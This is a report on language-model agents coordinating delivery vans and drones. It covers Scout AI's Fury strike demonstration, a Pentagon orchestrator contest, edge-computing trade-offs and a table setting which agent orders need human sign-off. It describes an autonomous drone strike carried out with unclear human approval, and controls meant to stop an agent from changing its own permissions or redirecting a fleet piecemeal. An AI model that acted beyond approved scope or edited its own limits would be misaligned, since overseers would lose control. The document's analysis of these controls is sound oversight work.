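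Tuzov and colleagues' simulated missions took an average of 203.5 seconds with scripted assignments, compared with 252.2 and 260.0 seconds with two language models. The models' processing took another 9.5 and 31.6 seconds, measured on a different clock. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the software version and the way robots received jobs also varied. All the runs in the final set succeeded, but only because the researchers had replaced two incomplete runs with new ones after adding a rule against duplicate pickups.

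For path planning, the evidence against using a language model alone is clearer. Tuzov and colleagues cite earlier tests in which models failed to find workable paths for several robots in rooms and mazes, and give that task to a dedicated planner. For task assignment, *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) reports that, in simulated tests of a method called OATH, better assignments saved more time on the robots' routes than they took to compute.

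### Scout AI's Fury

Scout AI's Fury gives language models a much larger role than FLEET does. In the demonstration the company published on 18 February 2026, Fury's ground vehicle and drones found and destroyed a truck in central California. *An AI Brain to Control an Army of Robots* gives an example command: "destroy the blue truck 500 meters east of the airfield and send confirmation."

According to Jacobs, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. These smaller models sent commands to the software that drives or flies each machine. The ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, which headed for the truck. One drone detonated an explosive charge on impact. Scout AI says that when one drone identified the truck, Fury redirected the others, and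 that the mission ended with an assessment of the damage.

Fury uses vision-language-action models. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that such a model takes in video of a robot's surroundings and a written instruction, and produces commands for the robot. This differs from the hybrid above, where the language model describes the problem and an optimiser chooses the plan; Scout AI does not mention an optimiser.

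Fury also writes commands for each machine's own interface. Scout AI says that Fury reads the machine's documentation and produces structured instructions, without any change to the existing flight controls or driving software. This could save a lot of work in a mixed fleet, because engineers normally write a separate adapter for every make of drone. But a model that writes new commands is less predictable than a tested adapter and could make new mistakes, such as giving a height above sea level to a drone that needs height above its take-off point. A fleet that works this way needs a program to check every command for units, ranges and allowed actions.

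The accounts differ on what people did during the strike. Scout AI says Fury submitted its plan to the commander for approval before acting, and kept a human operator "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs writes that the system carried out the strike sequence "without real-time human intervention".

Both can be true. The commander may have approved the whole plan, including the strike, and then only watched. In that case, nobody needed to intervene, and Scout AI could still say that someone was supervising. In Huq and Reyes's terms, that person would be "on the loop".

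The commander may also have approved less than it seems. The commander could have agreed to a plan to destroy a blue truck before any drone had found one, leaving the software to decide which vehicle matched. That makes little difference on a test site with one target truck, but with two blue trucks nearby, the software would have chosen which one to destroy. Fury also adjusts its plan as the situation changes, so the plan it carried out may not have been the one the commander approved. Neither account makes clear whether changes went back for approval, or whether the commander had the ability and the time to stop the strike.

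Apart from the rules on autonomous weapons, the same questions apply to deliveries. A dispatcher who approves sending blood samples by drone may assume it will land on the hospital's pad. If the pad closes and the agent picks a car park instead, it's unclear whether her approval still applies.

The demonstration shows that Fury has completed a mission with real machines, and Scout AI says it did so without scripted control or manual operation. But a film chosen by the company can't show how often the system fails, and Scout AI doesn't say how many attempts it made. Jacobs reports that Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor and former Pentagon official, warned that it is hard to verify whether such models behave reliably. Scout AI says that Fury also enforces limits on timing, priorities and authority, but doesn't say whether a separate program checks them. If the planning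 model enforces its own limits, one misreading could affect both the plan and the check.

### The Pentagon's orchestrator contest

In January 2026, the Pentagon launched a contest for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator with up to $100 million in awards, according to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The contest has rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. Officials want operators to give commands by voice, text or touch, without programming each machine.

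Breaking Defense (2026) quotes two sample commands from the contest's guidance. "Place crafts 1-5 in echelon left" specifies the machines and a standard formation, so a program can check the result. The second tells the machines to hold position, save battery and wait for more orders unless a threat crosses a named line. It leaves the software to decide what counts as a threat, how much battery to save and what to do if a threat crosses the line.

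Some companies are limiting what the language model does. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) cites unnamed people who say OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm or have authority over targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that several defence officials want generative AI limited to translation, while SpaceX and xAI are working together on the whole project. Translation errors can still do harm, as the example of the column that became a side-by-side line shows, but other software can check the output before anything moves.

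According to ExecutiveGov, the department said in a November update that evaluators test each entry live and judge whether it reduces the operator's workload and can work with different kinds of unmanned vehicle. Both criteria matter for a civilian fleet with vans and drones from different makers, but neither measures how good the plans are or how often the software misinterprets a command. Software can also reduce workload by omitting questions that the operator needs to answer.

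When the contest opened, Lieutenant General Frank Donovan said that the person in charge must always understand what the system is doing and why. It would be useful to measure this, for example by pausing a test and asking operators what each machine will do next, but it isn't among the criteria listed in the November account. The contest has run well past the six months reported by The Decoder, and the department plans to publish results when it ends.

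### DeepFleet: learning from how robots move

The assignment formula gives each trip a fixed cost, whatever the other vehicles do, and neither the optimiser nor the language model corrects this weakness. A table of fixed driving times would have been wrong for the 20 vans in the narrow lane described earlier. A planner needs some way to predict congestion.

*DeepFleet* (2025) describes four models that Amazon Robotics trained on records of its warehouse robots' positions, goals and interactions. The models predict what the robots will do next, much as a language model predicts the next word, but they aren't language models.

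The four models represent the floor differently. One follows each robot and its nearest neighbours, while another treats the whole floor as a picture in which each robot is one pixel. Amazon tested how well each model predicted 60 seconds ahead, using seven days of data from seven floors that it had left out of training.

| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Position error | Congestion error |
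|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and its neighbours | 97 million | About 5 million | 8.68 m | 3.40% |
| Robots plus whole floor | 840 million | About 700,000 | 16.11 m | 9.60% |
| Floor as a picture | 900 million | About 3 million | 25.02 m | 186.56% |
| Floor as a network of points | 13 million | About 2 million | 10.75 m | 14.22% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths after the researchers aligned them in time, so it only partly reflects a robot arriving earlier or later than predicted. The congestion error compares the predicted and actual share of travel time that robots lose because of other robots. If the true share were 20%, an error of 3.4% would mean predicting about 19.3% or 20.7%. The largest model did worst and the smallest came second on position, although differences in training data make a strict comparison difficult. Amazon concludes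 that models do better when they learn local interactions than when they give every robot a view of the whole floor.

These results measure how well DeepFleet forecasts. Amazon hopes to use it for congestion forecasts, route changes and rescheduling, but it didn't control any robots in the tests. A forecast also doesn't choose a plan, though an optimiser could use one to update driving times before assigning jobs, then rerun the forecast to check whether the new plan creates a jam elsewhere.

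A city fleet would find this harder to copy because its vans share the road with cyclists, buses and delivery lorries that send no data to the depot, while warehouse robots move between marked points on a closed floor. The fleet would also have far less data to learn from. Even if all 40 vans in the example fleet drove day and night, they would need about 14 years to collect the 5 million hours behind Amazon's most accurate model. Until it has such data, the operator can add a delay to a narrow street's driving time for each van already there.

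## Choosing where each decision is computed

A planner that works well in a data centre may be too slow on a drone, and one small enough for the drone may plan badly. So for each decision, the operator has to choose both a program and where to run it: on the machine itself, on a nearby edge server or in the cloud.

For some decisions, the need for a fast answer determines where they are computed. A drone cruising at 15 metres a second flies 30 metres while a language model takes two seconds to answer. If a crane cable hangs 20 metres ahead, the drone hits it before the answer arrives. Two seconds is realistic. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that three hosted models took between 1.6 and 2.8 seconds on average to produce a short structured answer. Some answers took more than 4.7 seconds, in which the same drone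 would cover 70 metres.

A small dedicated program on the drone should therefore handle obstacle avoidance. The navigation network in *FlowPilot* (2026) takes about 10 milliseconds to run on a Jetson Orin NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots. A drone flying at 15 metres a second moves about 15 centimetres in that time.

A language model can still plan the flight. *PEACE* (2026) describes a drone agent that calls its model once to write the mission plan, and again only if a step fails. In a simulated swarm in *SkySim* (2026), a hosted model took 34 to 50 seconds on average to turn a command into drone positions, while a local safety filter ran 20 times a second.

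### Machine, edge server and cloud

Fleet coordination and planning allow more time, so other differences matter too.

| | On the machine | Edge server at the depot | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | No network delay, but large models run slowly | A short radio hop, then faster computing | A radio hop and a long-distance network, then the fastest computing |
| Computing power | Small models, because of weight, heat and memory | Larger models, which all the depot's machines share | The largest models |
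| Energy | Comes out of the machine's battery | Mains power, plus some battery power for the radio | Mains power, plus some battery power for the radio |
| When a link fails | Keeps working, without news of the other machines | Serves only the machines it can still reach | The whole depot loses it if the internet connection fails |

*Offload or Overload* (2026), a measurement study of mobile robots, divides the delay of a remote answer into computing time, the wireless link and, for the cloud, the long-distance network. A stronger remote computer reduces computing time, sometimes by more than the network adds. In tests for *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026), a server reached over Wi-Fi 7 answered up to about three times faster than the robot's own Jetson AGX Thor. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) shows a much smaller difference,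 with averages of 196 milliseconds for a remote server and 204 for a Thor on the robot. The server's times varied more and occasionally spiked, so the Thor is better for any decision with a deadline, even though it is slightly slower on average.

Hosted models also differ widely in response time. *Drones that Think on their Feet* (2025) tested models on picking emergency landing sites. The fastest hosted model took 3.8 seconds and the slowest took 25.8, while a smaller model on a local computer took 8.6.

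A weak radio link can matter more than any of this. The drone in *ActiveFly-Bench* (2026) used 5-megabit Wi-Fi and spent about 120 milliseconds of each 390-millisecond control loop sending an image to its ground station. Cai and colleagues' field radio carried about 100 kilobits a second, so one small photograph would take eight seconds to send, while a 150-character description of the same scene would take about a hundredth of a second.

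### How fast language models run on small computers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An order that names a van, a charger and a departure time might need about 50 tokens, including the software's formatting. *EdgeReasoning* (Kubwimana and Huang, 2025) tested the Jetson AGX Orin, *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) tested cheaper boards, and *From Single-Shot QA to Continuous Perception* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the newer AGX Thor. The speeds they report imply the following times for an order of that length.

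| Computer | Model size (parameters) | Tokens per second | Time for 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5, processor only | 1–1.5 billion | Under 0.4 | Over 2 minutes |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with an AI accelerator | 1–1.5 billion | 2–6 | 8–25 seconds |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 1–1.5 billion | 9–10 | 5–6 seconds |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 1.5 billion | About 42 | 1.2 seconds |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 8 billion | 10 | 5 seconds |
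| Jetson AGX Orin | 14 billion | About 5 | 9 seconds |
| Jetson AGX Thor | 3 billion | 66 | 0.8 seconds |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The AGX Orin figures are for models at 16-bit precision, whereas the other two teams compressed theirs to four bits. When Kubwimana and Huang also compressed their models to four bits, answers came two to five times faster and accuracy fell by 0.6% to 6.2%. The Jetson AGX figures also leave out the time the model needs to process its instructions, which can be long for an agent with many tools. In *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, Ramos Silva and Burke (2026) gave their models a tool list of about 23,300 tokens. One model running on a laptop used all the time allowed for its trials without issuing a command.

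Models that write out their reasoning before they answer are slower still. On multiple-choice questions, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model took 87 seconds on the AGX Orin, which is too long for a van one minute from its last turn-off. An ordinary model of the same size took 6.6 seconds, but the reasoning model's accuracy was 5.7% higher.

One way to avoid the delay is to call the model less often. Cai and colleagues' drone uses a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which takes about 0.8 seconds on an Orin NX to determine whether a kind of object moves and how much room to leave around it. The drone stores the result and reuses it for every later object of the same kind. In 20 simulated flights through a town, it never had to call the model after start-up.

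Small models also make more mistakes. In Cai and colleagues' simulated landings on an open field with moving people and a moving vehicle, an ordinary planner succeeded in 34% of trials. Adding the small model's advice reduced this to 6%, because wrong or malformed answers disrupted the planner. Success rose to 96% once the team gave the model relevant passages from a safety guide and restricted its answers to a fixed format. They made both changes at once, so it's unclear which helped more.

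Ramos Silva and Burke found a similar gap in simulated drone missions. Eight of their eleven hosted models completed at least 90% of their trials on six flying missions. Two of the models with 4 to 8 billion parameters that ran on a laptop ran the whole set of tests. Both completed a basic flight and stayed inside the permitted area when tested, but failed the same six multi-step missions. Each local model flew each mission only once, and newer small models may do better. Still, an operator can't assume that a model can coordinate a fleet just because it fits on the computer.

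### What an answer costs in battery

Duan and colleagues measured 943 joules for a 256-token answer from a model with 12 billion parameters on the AGX Thor. A 50-watt-hour battery could power at most 191 such answers. *Agentic AI Meets Edge Computing in Autonomous UAV Swarms* (Nguyen, Truong and Le, 2026) simulates drones at a wildfire and assumes power figures for flight that add up to 165 watts at 15 metres a second. At that rate, one answer uses about as much energy as six seconds of flight, so an occasional replan adds little to a drone's energy use.

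Interpreting a camera feed takes a lot of energy. The models that Duan and colleagues tested used 15 to 119 joules to read one image, before generating any text. From these single-image measurements, the team calculated that if a model reads ten images and then gives a ten-token order, the images account for 92–97% of the energy. They didn't test a running camera. While reading images, the Thor drew 53 to 66 watts, or 32–40% of the power the simulated drone needs to fly. Reusing the result for near-identical frames would save most of the energy used to read images.

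*A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) reports that a server with a graphics card computed answers fastest, while a Jetson Orin used less energy. The energy saving matters less at a depot with mains power.

### Working through a lost link

Meyer and Larmanjat (2026), in *Disconnected but resilient*, recommend that an agent use a large hosted model while it has a connection and switch to a smaller local one when the connection fails, keeping the current context. Both work for Google Cloud, which sells this kind of system. The switch keeps the agent running, but with a weaker planner just when conditions have got worse. An operator should test the local model on the jobs it will take over. An optimiser on the depot server gives the same plan with or without the internet, provided its data is up to date.

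A task already under way can continue after a link is lost if a computer still in contact with the machine holds the plan. In one of Ramos Silva and Burke's simulated tests, a 37.8-minute drone mission continued through a four-minute disconnection because the server that talks to the drone stored the mission's progress. A fixed script gave the commands in that test. When language models supervised the same mission, six of nine scored trials failed.

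The server's own tools were part of the cause. They reported progress on the whole mission to the model, although the server had stored only the progress of the current leg, and some models acted on these reports. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that whichever component holds a mission's state should also be the one to report it. The same rule is useful for landing pads and chargers.

A machine that loses contact can carry out its fallback, but its information soon goes out of date. In TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity*, Andreas Hellander, chief executive of the supplier Scaleout, warns that targeting based on incomplete or outdated information is risky and that local logistics decisions may not suit the wider force. His examples are military, but a depot makes the same kind of error when it relies on outdated information and sends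 a van to an occupied charger.

### The wildfire simulation

Nguyen and colleagues describe three architectures for a drone swarm. In the standalone version, each drone carries sensors and a small language model, and the drones coordinate over a Wi-Fi network they form themselves. The edge-enabled version adds a mobile ground station near the fire, where a larger model plans for the whole swarm and people can watch and intervene. The third version adds the cloud, which stores data, builds maps of large areas and updates the models. In that version, the drones' models also produce quick approximate answers, which a larger model at the ground station checks and corrects.

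The team simulated the edge-enabled version. At the ground station, an image-recognition program marks the burning area on a satellite picture. The software divides this area into squares about 450 metres wide and puts a survey point at the centre of each. GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, then assigns the points to drones based on each drone's position and remaining energy. Its instructions are to keep flights short, share the work evenly and avoid overlaps. On each drone, TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, plans the route between that drone's points. The drones fly these routes, look for people and fire, and report back.

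The pictures came from a speeded-up NASA video, and the area of the 2025 Eaton fire near Los Angeles gave about 300 survey points. As the fire spread, the ground station redrew its edge and reassigned the points. Nguyen and colleagues compared the mission times with those of a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the cheapest remaining pair of drone and point. The cost of giving point j to drone i is

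Cᵢⱼ = dᵢⱼ + λ · 800 · max(0, nᵢ − n̄)

where dᵢⱼ is the distance, nᵢ is the number of points the drone already has, n̄ is the average for all drones and λ sets the weight of the penalty for overloading one drone.

| Drones | Language-model planner | Greedy method |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Under 25 minutes | Over 30 minutes |
| 12 | Under 17 minutes | Over 22 minutes |

These times are physically plausible. Neighbouring points are 450 metres apart, so a drone flying at the simulated speed of 15 metres a second takes 30 seconds to get from one to the next. Flying between 300 points would therefore take eight drones at least 18 minutes and twelve drones at least 12. The remaining time, at most seven minutes for eight drones and five for twelve, has to cover the flight to the first point and any detours, which leaves little time to circle over a possible survivor.

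Adding drones didn't always help. While the fire was small, 8 drones worked better than 12, which could lead GPT-4.1 to invent survey points, leave some out or assign some to two drones. Once the fire had grown, 8 drones had so many points each that TinyLlama planned poor routes and missed some points. In a real search, an invented point wastes part of a flight, but a missed one could leave a survivor unfound.

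TinyLlama's difficulties aren't surprising. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) reports that the model got 18.0% of MMLU questions right when run on a Jetson Orin Nano. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing should get about 25%.

Nguyen and colleagues present their results as evidence for edge computing, but their main planner, GPT-4.1, didn't run at the edge. The simulation ran on a laptop that called it over the internet. A real ground station built this way would lose its planner whenever it lost its internet connection, and the results don't show how well a model small enough to run on a ground station would perform. They also report no runs in which a link or the ground station failed, so their claim of resilience is untested. They give no response times for either model, and they measure mission time from when the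 drones receive their tasks, which apparently leaves out GPT-4.1's planning time.

The new system completed missions faster than the greedy method, but took about as long as an earlier language-model planner designed for warehouse robots. It visited a larger share of the survey points than that planner. Nguyen and colleagues credit this to their checks and to coordination between the ground station and the drones, but they report no run without the checks, so their results don't show how much the checks contributed.

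A greedy method is also easy to beat, as the assignment example with three vans showed. An optimiser would be a fairer comparison. Once the software has drawn the grid, everything the planner needs is numerical, and an optimiser that works from a fixed list of points can't produce a point that isn't on the list.

The check on GPT-4.1's plan can miss errors because it only compares the total number of points assigned to the drones with the number on the map. Suppose the map has points 1 to 4. If one drone gets points 1 and 2 and another gets points 2 and 3, the total is four and the plan passes, although two drones will visit point 2 and none will visit point 4. The drones check TinyLlama's routes in the same way. When a count is wrong, the software sends the model a description of the error and requests a new plan, but the published algorithm then sends out this second plan without counting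 again. A better check would confirm that each point on the map appears exactly once, and would run on every new plan. It would take a few lines of code and almost no computing time.

### When two servers book the same landing pad

The wildfire system has one ground station. With two edge servers, more of a fleet can keep working when one server fails, but the servers' decisions can conflict.

Suppose the example fleet's two depots both send drones to the same hospital pad, and their servers share a list of bookings. At 14:40 the connection between the servers breaks. At 14:42 the first server books the pad's 14:50 slot for one of its drones. The second server's copy of the list still shows that slot as free, so at 14:43 it books the slot for another drone. Both orders pass every check, and both drones arrive over the pad at the same time.

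Software engineers call this a split brain. It is hard to prevent because when the servers lose contact, neither can detect whether the other has crashed or only the link has failed. If each treats the lost contact as a crash and takes over all the pads, they will make conflicting bookings, but if both stop as a precaution, a single broken cable can idle both depots.

The simplest protection is to give every shared resource a single owner. If the first server owns the hospital pad, the second has to request a slot from it. The second depot then can't use the pad whenever the link is down, even if the pad is empty, and nobody can book it if the owner crashes. A small computer at the pad could be the owner instead. Either depot could then book as long as it could connect to that computer, though the operator would have one more device to power, secure and repair.

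Reservations that expire limit how long a failure can tie up a pad. For example, the owner might reserve the pad for a drone from the second depot until 14:55. If the link breaks at 14:40, the drone can still land, because the owner won't reassign the pad before the reservation expires. But if the drone diverts elsewhere at 14:41, its server can't release the reservation, and the pad may stay empty for 14 minutes. Shorter reservations waste less time but need more frequent renewal, so a brief radio dropout could make a drone lose its pad in mid-flight.

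Expiry also depends on clocks. A drone whose clock runs 20 seconds slow will treat its reservation as valid for 20 seconds after it has expired on the owner's clock. The owner should therefore wait a little longer than the largest likely clock error before granting the pad again. The owner also needs a sensor or camera at the pad, because a drone with a broken rotor will still be there when its reservation ends.

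Ownership itself can expire in the same way, so that the second server can take over after a crash. Two servers can't outvote each other on which may take over, but a third, smaller server at another site can break the tie. The depot that can still reach this third server manages the shared pads, and the other depot must stop booking them when its ownership expires.

Putting a time limit on each order protects against late delivery. Suppose an order to land at the hospital is stuck in a radio queue and reaches the drone at 14:58, when the pad is already reserved for another machine. If the order was valid only until 14:52, the drone discards it. The drone will sometimes discard an order that was still safe to follow, and it needs a fallback for when it has no valid order. Each order also needs a sequence number, so that an older order can't replace a newer one while both are valid. Time limits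 don't prevent the double booking, because both servers' orders were still valid.

Two servers that lose contact with each other can both keep issuing orders if a duplicate would do little harm. If each sends a van to collect the same parcel, the fleet wastes one trip, which the operator may prefer to leaving the parcel where it is. For landing pads, gates and narrow lanes, a duplicate order could cause a collision or a blockage, so it is safer to let one depot wait.

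### Agents in mobile-network base stations

An edge server can be at a mobile base station instead of a depot. The network operator could run the agent on the computer that already handles the station's radio signals, which would save a network hop and give the agent direct information about signal quality. *Agentic AI-RAN Empowering Synergetic Sensing, Communication, Computing, and Control* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an indoor prototype in which a 5G base station and a model with 2.8 billion parameters shared one Nvidia A100X processor. The model guided a DJI drone to objects such as a chair.

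Each cycle took about 500 to 680 milliseconds from input to command, most of it spent running the model. That is fast enough for fleet coordination but too slow for avoiding obstacles at high speed. The drone completed its task within 15 seconds in about 70% of 20 trials.

When Sun and colleagues ran the model and the radio software on the same processor and separated them only in software, bursts of work from the model made the radio software miss its deadlines, and the drone couldn't complete its task reliably. They had to divide the hardware, with 60% for communication and 40% for the model. The model ran out of memory when it had only a quarter of the processor, and the link became unstable when the radio software had only a quarter. A network operator would need to be sure this division was reliable before sharing a base station that also carries emergency calls.

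The prototype used a single base station and did not cover coordination between stations. A drone delivering across a city would pass from one station to the next, and each handover would need a rule for when the old station's agent stops giving orders and the new station's agent starts.

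## Deciding what needs human sign-off

The authority table sets the agent's permissions for the decisions in the inventory. For each kind of order, it states whether the agent may act alone, must notify someone, must wait for sign-off or may not act at all. It also states what happens if nobody answers in time, because a drone in the air can't wait indefinitely.

### Four classes of authority

Under "act and record", the agent issues the order and logs it, and nobody has to look at it that day. This suits orders that are easy to undo and can't injure anyone, such as assigning a parcel to an idle van.

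Under "act, notify and allow reversal", the order takes effect at once, and a supervisor gets a message with a way to undo it. If she typically needs a minute to notice the message, a minute to judge it and 30 seconds to undo the order, the order must stay reversible for at least two and a half minutes. A drone launch doesn't meet this requirement because nobody can undo it once the drone has left the pad. The agent can give the supervisor time to cancel by announcing each launch three minutes ahead.

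Under "propose and wait", the agent prepares an order but sends it only after a person approves. This suits orders that could injure someone before anyone could reverse them.

"Never act" covers orders the agent may not issue even with a supervisor's approval. Most are either decisions that belong to someone else, such as the fire service, or changes to the agent's own permissions.

The inventory's four questions determine the class of most orders: how long there is to decide, whether the order can be undone, who is exposed and how many machines it affects. Exposure and reversibility come first. If a wrong order could hurt someone and the supervisor couldn't undo it in time, the agent must wait for sign-off. If it could only annoy a customer and takes one click to undo, the agent can act and record. Most orders in between call for a notification. The number of machines can then move an order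 into a stricter class, so the agent may reroute one van on its own but not twenty.

Some decisions have to be made too quickly for human sign-off. A drone that has to divert may have only seconds, which is too little time for a supervisor to read a request, look at a map and answer. Instead, the operator can have a person approve a list of landing sites in advance and let the agent choose among them during the flight.

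The scores don't identify the "never act" orders. For those, the operator has to establish whose decision it is.

### When nobody answers

The agent should never treat silence as approval, so every "propose and wait" row needs a default action and a deadline after which the agent takes that action if no one has responded.

The deadline for a supervisor's answer is the last moment when the agent can still carry out the default. Suppose a drone finds its pad occupied and has enough charge to hover for eight minutes. The agent proposes landing on a playing field that nobody has approved. The default is to fly to a reserve pad, which uses as much charge as five minutes of hovering. That leaves three minutes for an answer, or two with a one-minute margin. If the first supervisor hasn't opened the request after one minute, the agent should send it to a second.

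If the link to the supervisors is down, they can't be notified of actions taken under "act, notify and allow reversal", or reverse them. The agent should then wait, except for orders that make people safer, such as taking a van with a brake fault off the road.

### The table for the example fleet

For the invented fleet of 40 vans and 12 drones, the table might look like this.

| Order | Class | If nobody answers in time |
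|---|---|---|
| Assign a parcel to an idle van | Act and record | No answer needed |
| Reorder overnight charging | Act and record | No answer needed |
| Reroute a van along approved streets | Act and record, within the caps below | No answer needed |
| Withdraw a van after a fault code | Act, notify and allow reversal | The van stays parked |
| Launch a drone on an approved route | Act, notify three minutes ahead and allow reversal | The drone takes off |
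| Divert a drone to an approved landing site | Act, notify and allow reversal | The drone lands there |
| Stop giving out new jobs | Act, notify and allow reversal | Machines finish their current jobs and wait |
| Return a repaired van to service | Propose and wait | The van stays in the depot |
| Fly a drone over a new area | Propose and wait | A van takes the job |
| Release a row of vans from a depot | Propose and wait | The gate stays shut |
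| Ask a road authority to reserve a loading bay | Propose and wait | No request goes out |
| Text more than 50 customers at once | Propose and wait | No texts go out |
| Halt every machine at once | Propose and wait | The agent gives out no new jobs |
| Override an emergency service's closure | Never act | Vans stay out of the street |
| Change this table or its caps | Never act | The old version stays in force |

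The agent can reorder charging without approval as long as every van still gets its four hours by 06:00. If a change would leave a van with less than that, it would affect the morning's customers, so the agent should notify a supervisor.

The agent may withdraw a van without human approval because a parked van endangers nobody. But undoing a withdrawal returns the van to service, so the supervisor's "undo" button should move the van to the front of the technician's queue instead of sending it straight back out. Clark (2026), in *Agentic AI has powerful potential, but human judgment is still essential*, also wants people to keep overseeing critical maintenance decisions.

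For drones, the operator has to define a "new area". The approved ground must extend well beyond the planned path, because a drone that loses power while flying at 15 metres a second, 60 metres up, comes down about 50 metres further on, ignoring air resistance. The person who approves the area can look for playgrounds, cranes and Saturday markets. The approval should expire after a few months, since a building site may have opened by then.

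An emergency closure is different because the supervisor can't approve an exception either. If the fire service has shut a street, she can phone to ask when it will reopen. If the closure notice expires at 16:00 but a van's camera still shows cones across the road, the agent should treat the street as closed until the fire service confirms it has reopened.

A fleet-wide halt takes effect within seconds, but the agent should wait for human sign-off because 52 stopped machines can block roads. Each van or drone already has its own functions for avoiding an immediate collision, and the agent can stop giving out jobs while a person decides whether a halt would help.

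As for the last row, an agent that can write software could easily propose a change to its own permissions. A comparable Pentagon instruction, which took effect on 8 September 2026, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated code changes to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. In the fleet, a person should make any change to an agent's permissions as well as approve it.

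### What an approval covers

A sign-off can also go out of date. In the earlier example, a dispatcher approved a flight to a hospital pad, but the agent then picked a car park. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a military version, in which a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one.

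The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, partly addresses when a system needs human sign-off. It requires a weapon to complete its attack within a time frame and an area that match the commander's intentions. If the weapon can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from the operator.

A delivery fleet can copy this. The sign-off for the blood samples would name the drone, the box, the hospital pad, one reserve pad and the latest landing time. The car park isn't on the list, so the agent would have to ask again. If nobody answered, the drone would fly to the reserve pad.

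### Caps on redirected machines

The table allows the agent to reroute one van without approval, so it could redirect the whole fleet one van at a time. To prevent this, a cap limits how many machines the agent may redirect in an hour before a person has to approve more.

One way to set the cap is to work out how many changes people can check. If each of the three supervisors can spend 20 minutes an hour on redirections and each check takes two minutes, together they can check 30 an hour. If one goes on a break, the cap should fall to 20.

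As in the inventory, the hourly cap of 30 should count machines, not orders. It should apply to any 60-minute period, because a count that restarted on the hour would let the agent redirect 30 machines at 10:59 and another 30 at 11:00. When the two depots' servers lose contact, each should fall back to a cap of 15, so that the combined limit stays at 30.

Each street needs its own limits as well. For the narrow lane described earlier, the limit was nine vans in ten minutes. A quiet residential street might also have a limit of 15 vehicles an hour, which the Waymo cars in Atlanta would have exceeded.

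A cap must never force the agent into the more dangerous choice. In the earlier example, a faulty software update made 30 vans report the same fault code. If the code signals a brake fault and the agent may withdraw only four vans an hour, it must not send the other 26 out because it has reached the cap. They should stay parked while it calls a supervisor. All 30 vans are idle with or without the withdrawal cap, but the cap alerts a supervisor within minutes, who can then find out whether the brakes or the update is to blame.

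### The case against sign-off

Waiting for human sign-off can do harm. Suppose a storm closes several roads and 20 vans need new routes. If three supervisors each take two minutes per request, the last answer comes after 14 minutes. If each van has only one minute before its last turn-off, even the first answers come too late, and all 20 drive into the traffic queue, including any that carry medical samples.

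Answering requests all day also wears people down. Suppose supervisors receive 200 requests in a shift and two of the proposed orders are wrong. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes. Someone who approves them all unread is right 198 times and may never hear about the two mistakes.

Experimental evidence suggests that people come to rely on a machine that is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), volunteers performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and followed its wrong advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

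False alarms make this worse. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance from the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further human error. It also advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose 10 of 1,000 van inspections involve a real fault. A program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the sound vans raises about 59 alerts, of which about one in seven is real. After dismissing several false alerts, a technician may well dismiss a real one.

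Sign-off can also be unfair to the person who gives it. If a supervisor has ten seconds and sees only the agent's own summary, she is on record as approving a decision she had no real chance to judge.

### The case for sign-off

People on site may know things that the sensors haven't detected. A technician who drives a repaired van round the yard may feel it pull to one side, even though its diagnostics show no fault. A loader may know that a colleague is kneeling behind the third van in the row. The software can't account for information it doesn't have, and often can't detect that the information is missing. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, including their own senses.

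A person can also stop the first mistake before the agent repeats it. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly controls equipment, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. The fault-code example shows how quickly this could happen in a fleet. The agencies add that taking part in decisions keeps people in practice, which matters when the AI fails and they have to run the depot by hand.

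Human sign-off also makes someone answerable for the result. If a van with bad brakes hits a cyclist, the cyclist's family will want to know who decided that it was fit to drive and why. A high score from the software is a poor answer, but a named technician can explain what she checked, and expecting to do so gives her a reason to check properly. The guidance states that "ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety."

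Human sign-off on an agent's order is worth the delay when the approver can find out something the agent can't, has time to do so, and can leave the request unanswered without putting anyone at risk. Returning a van to service meets all three conditions. If a van has to be rerouted with a minute to spare, none of them holds, so it is better for a person to approve a list of streets the agent can use beforehand.

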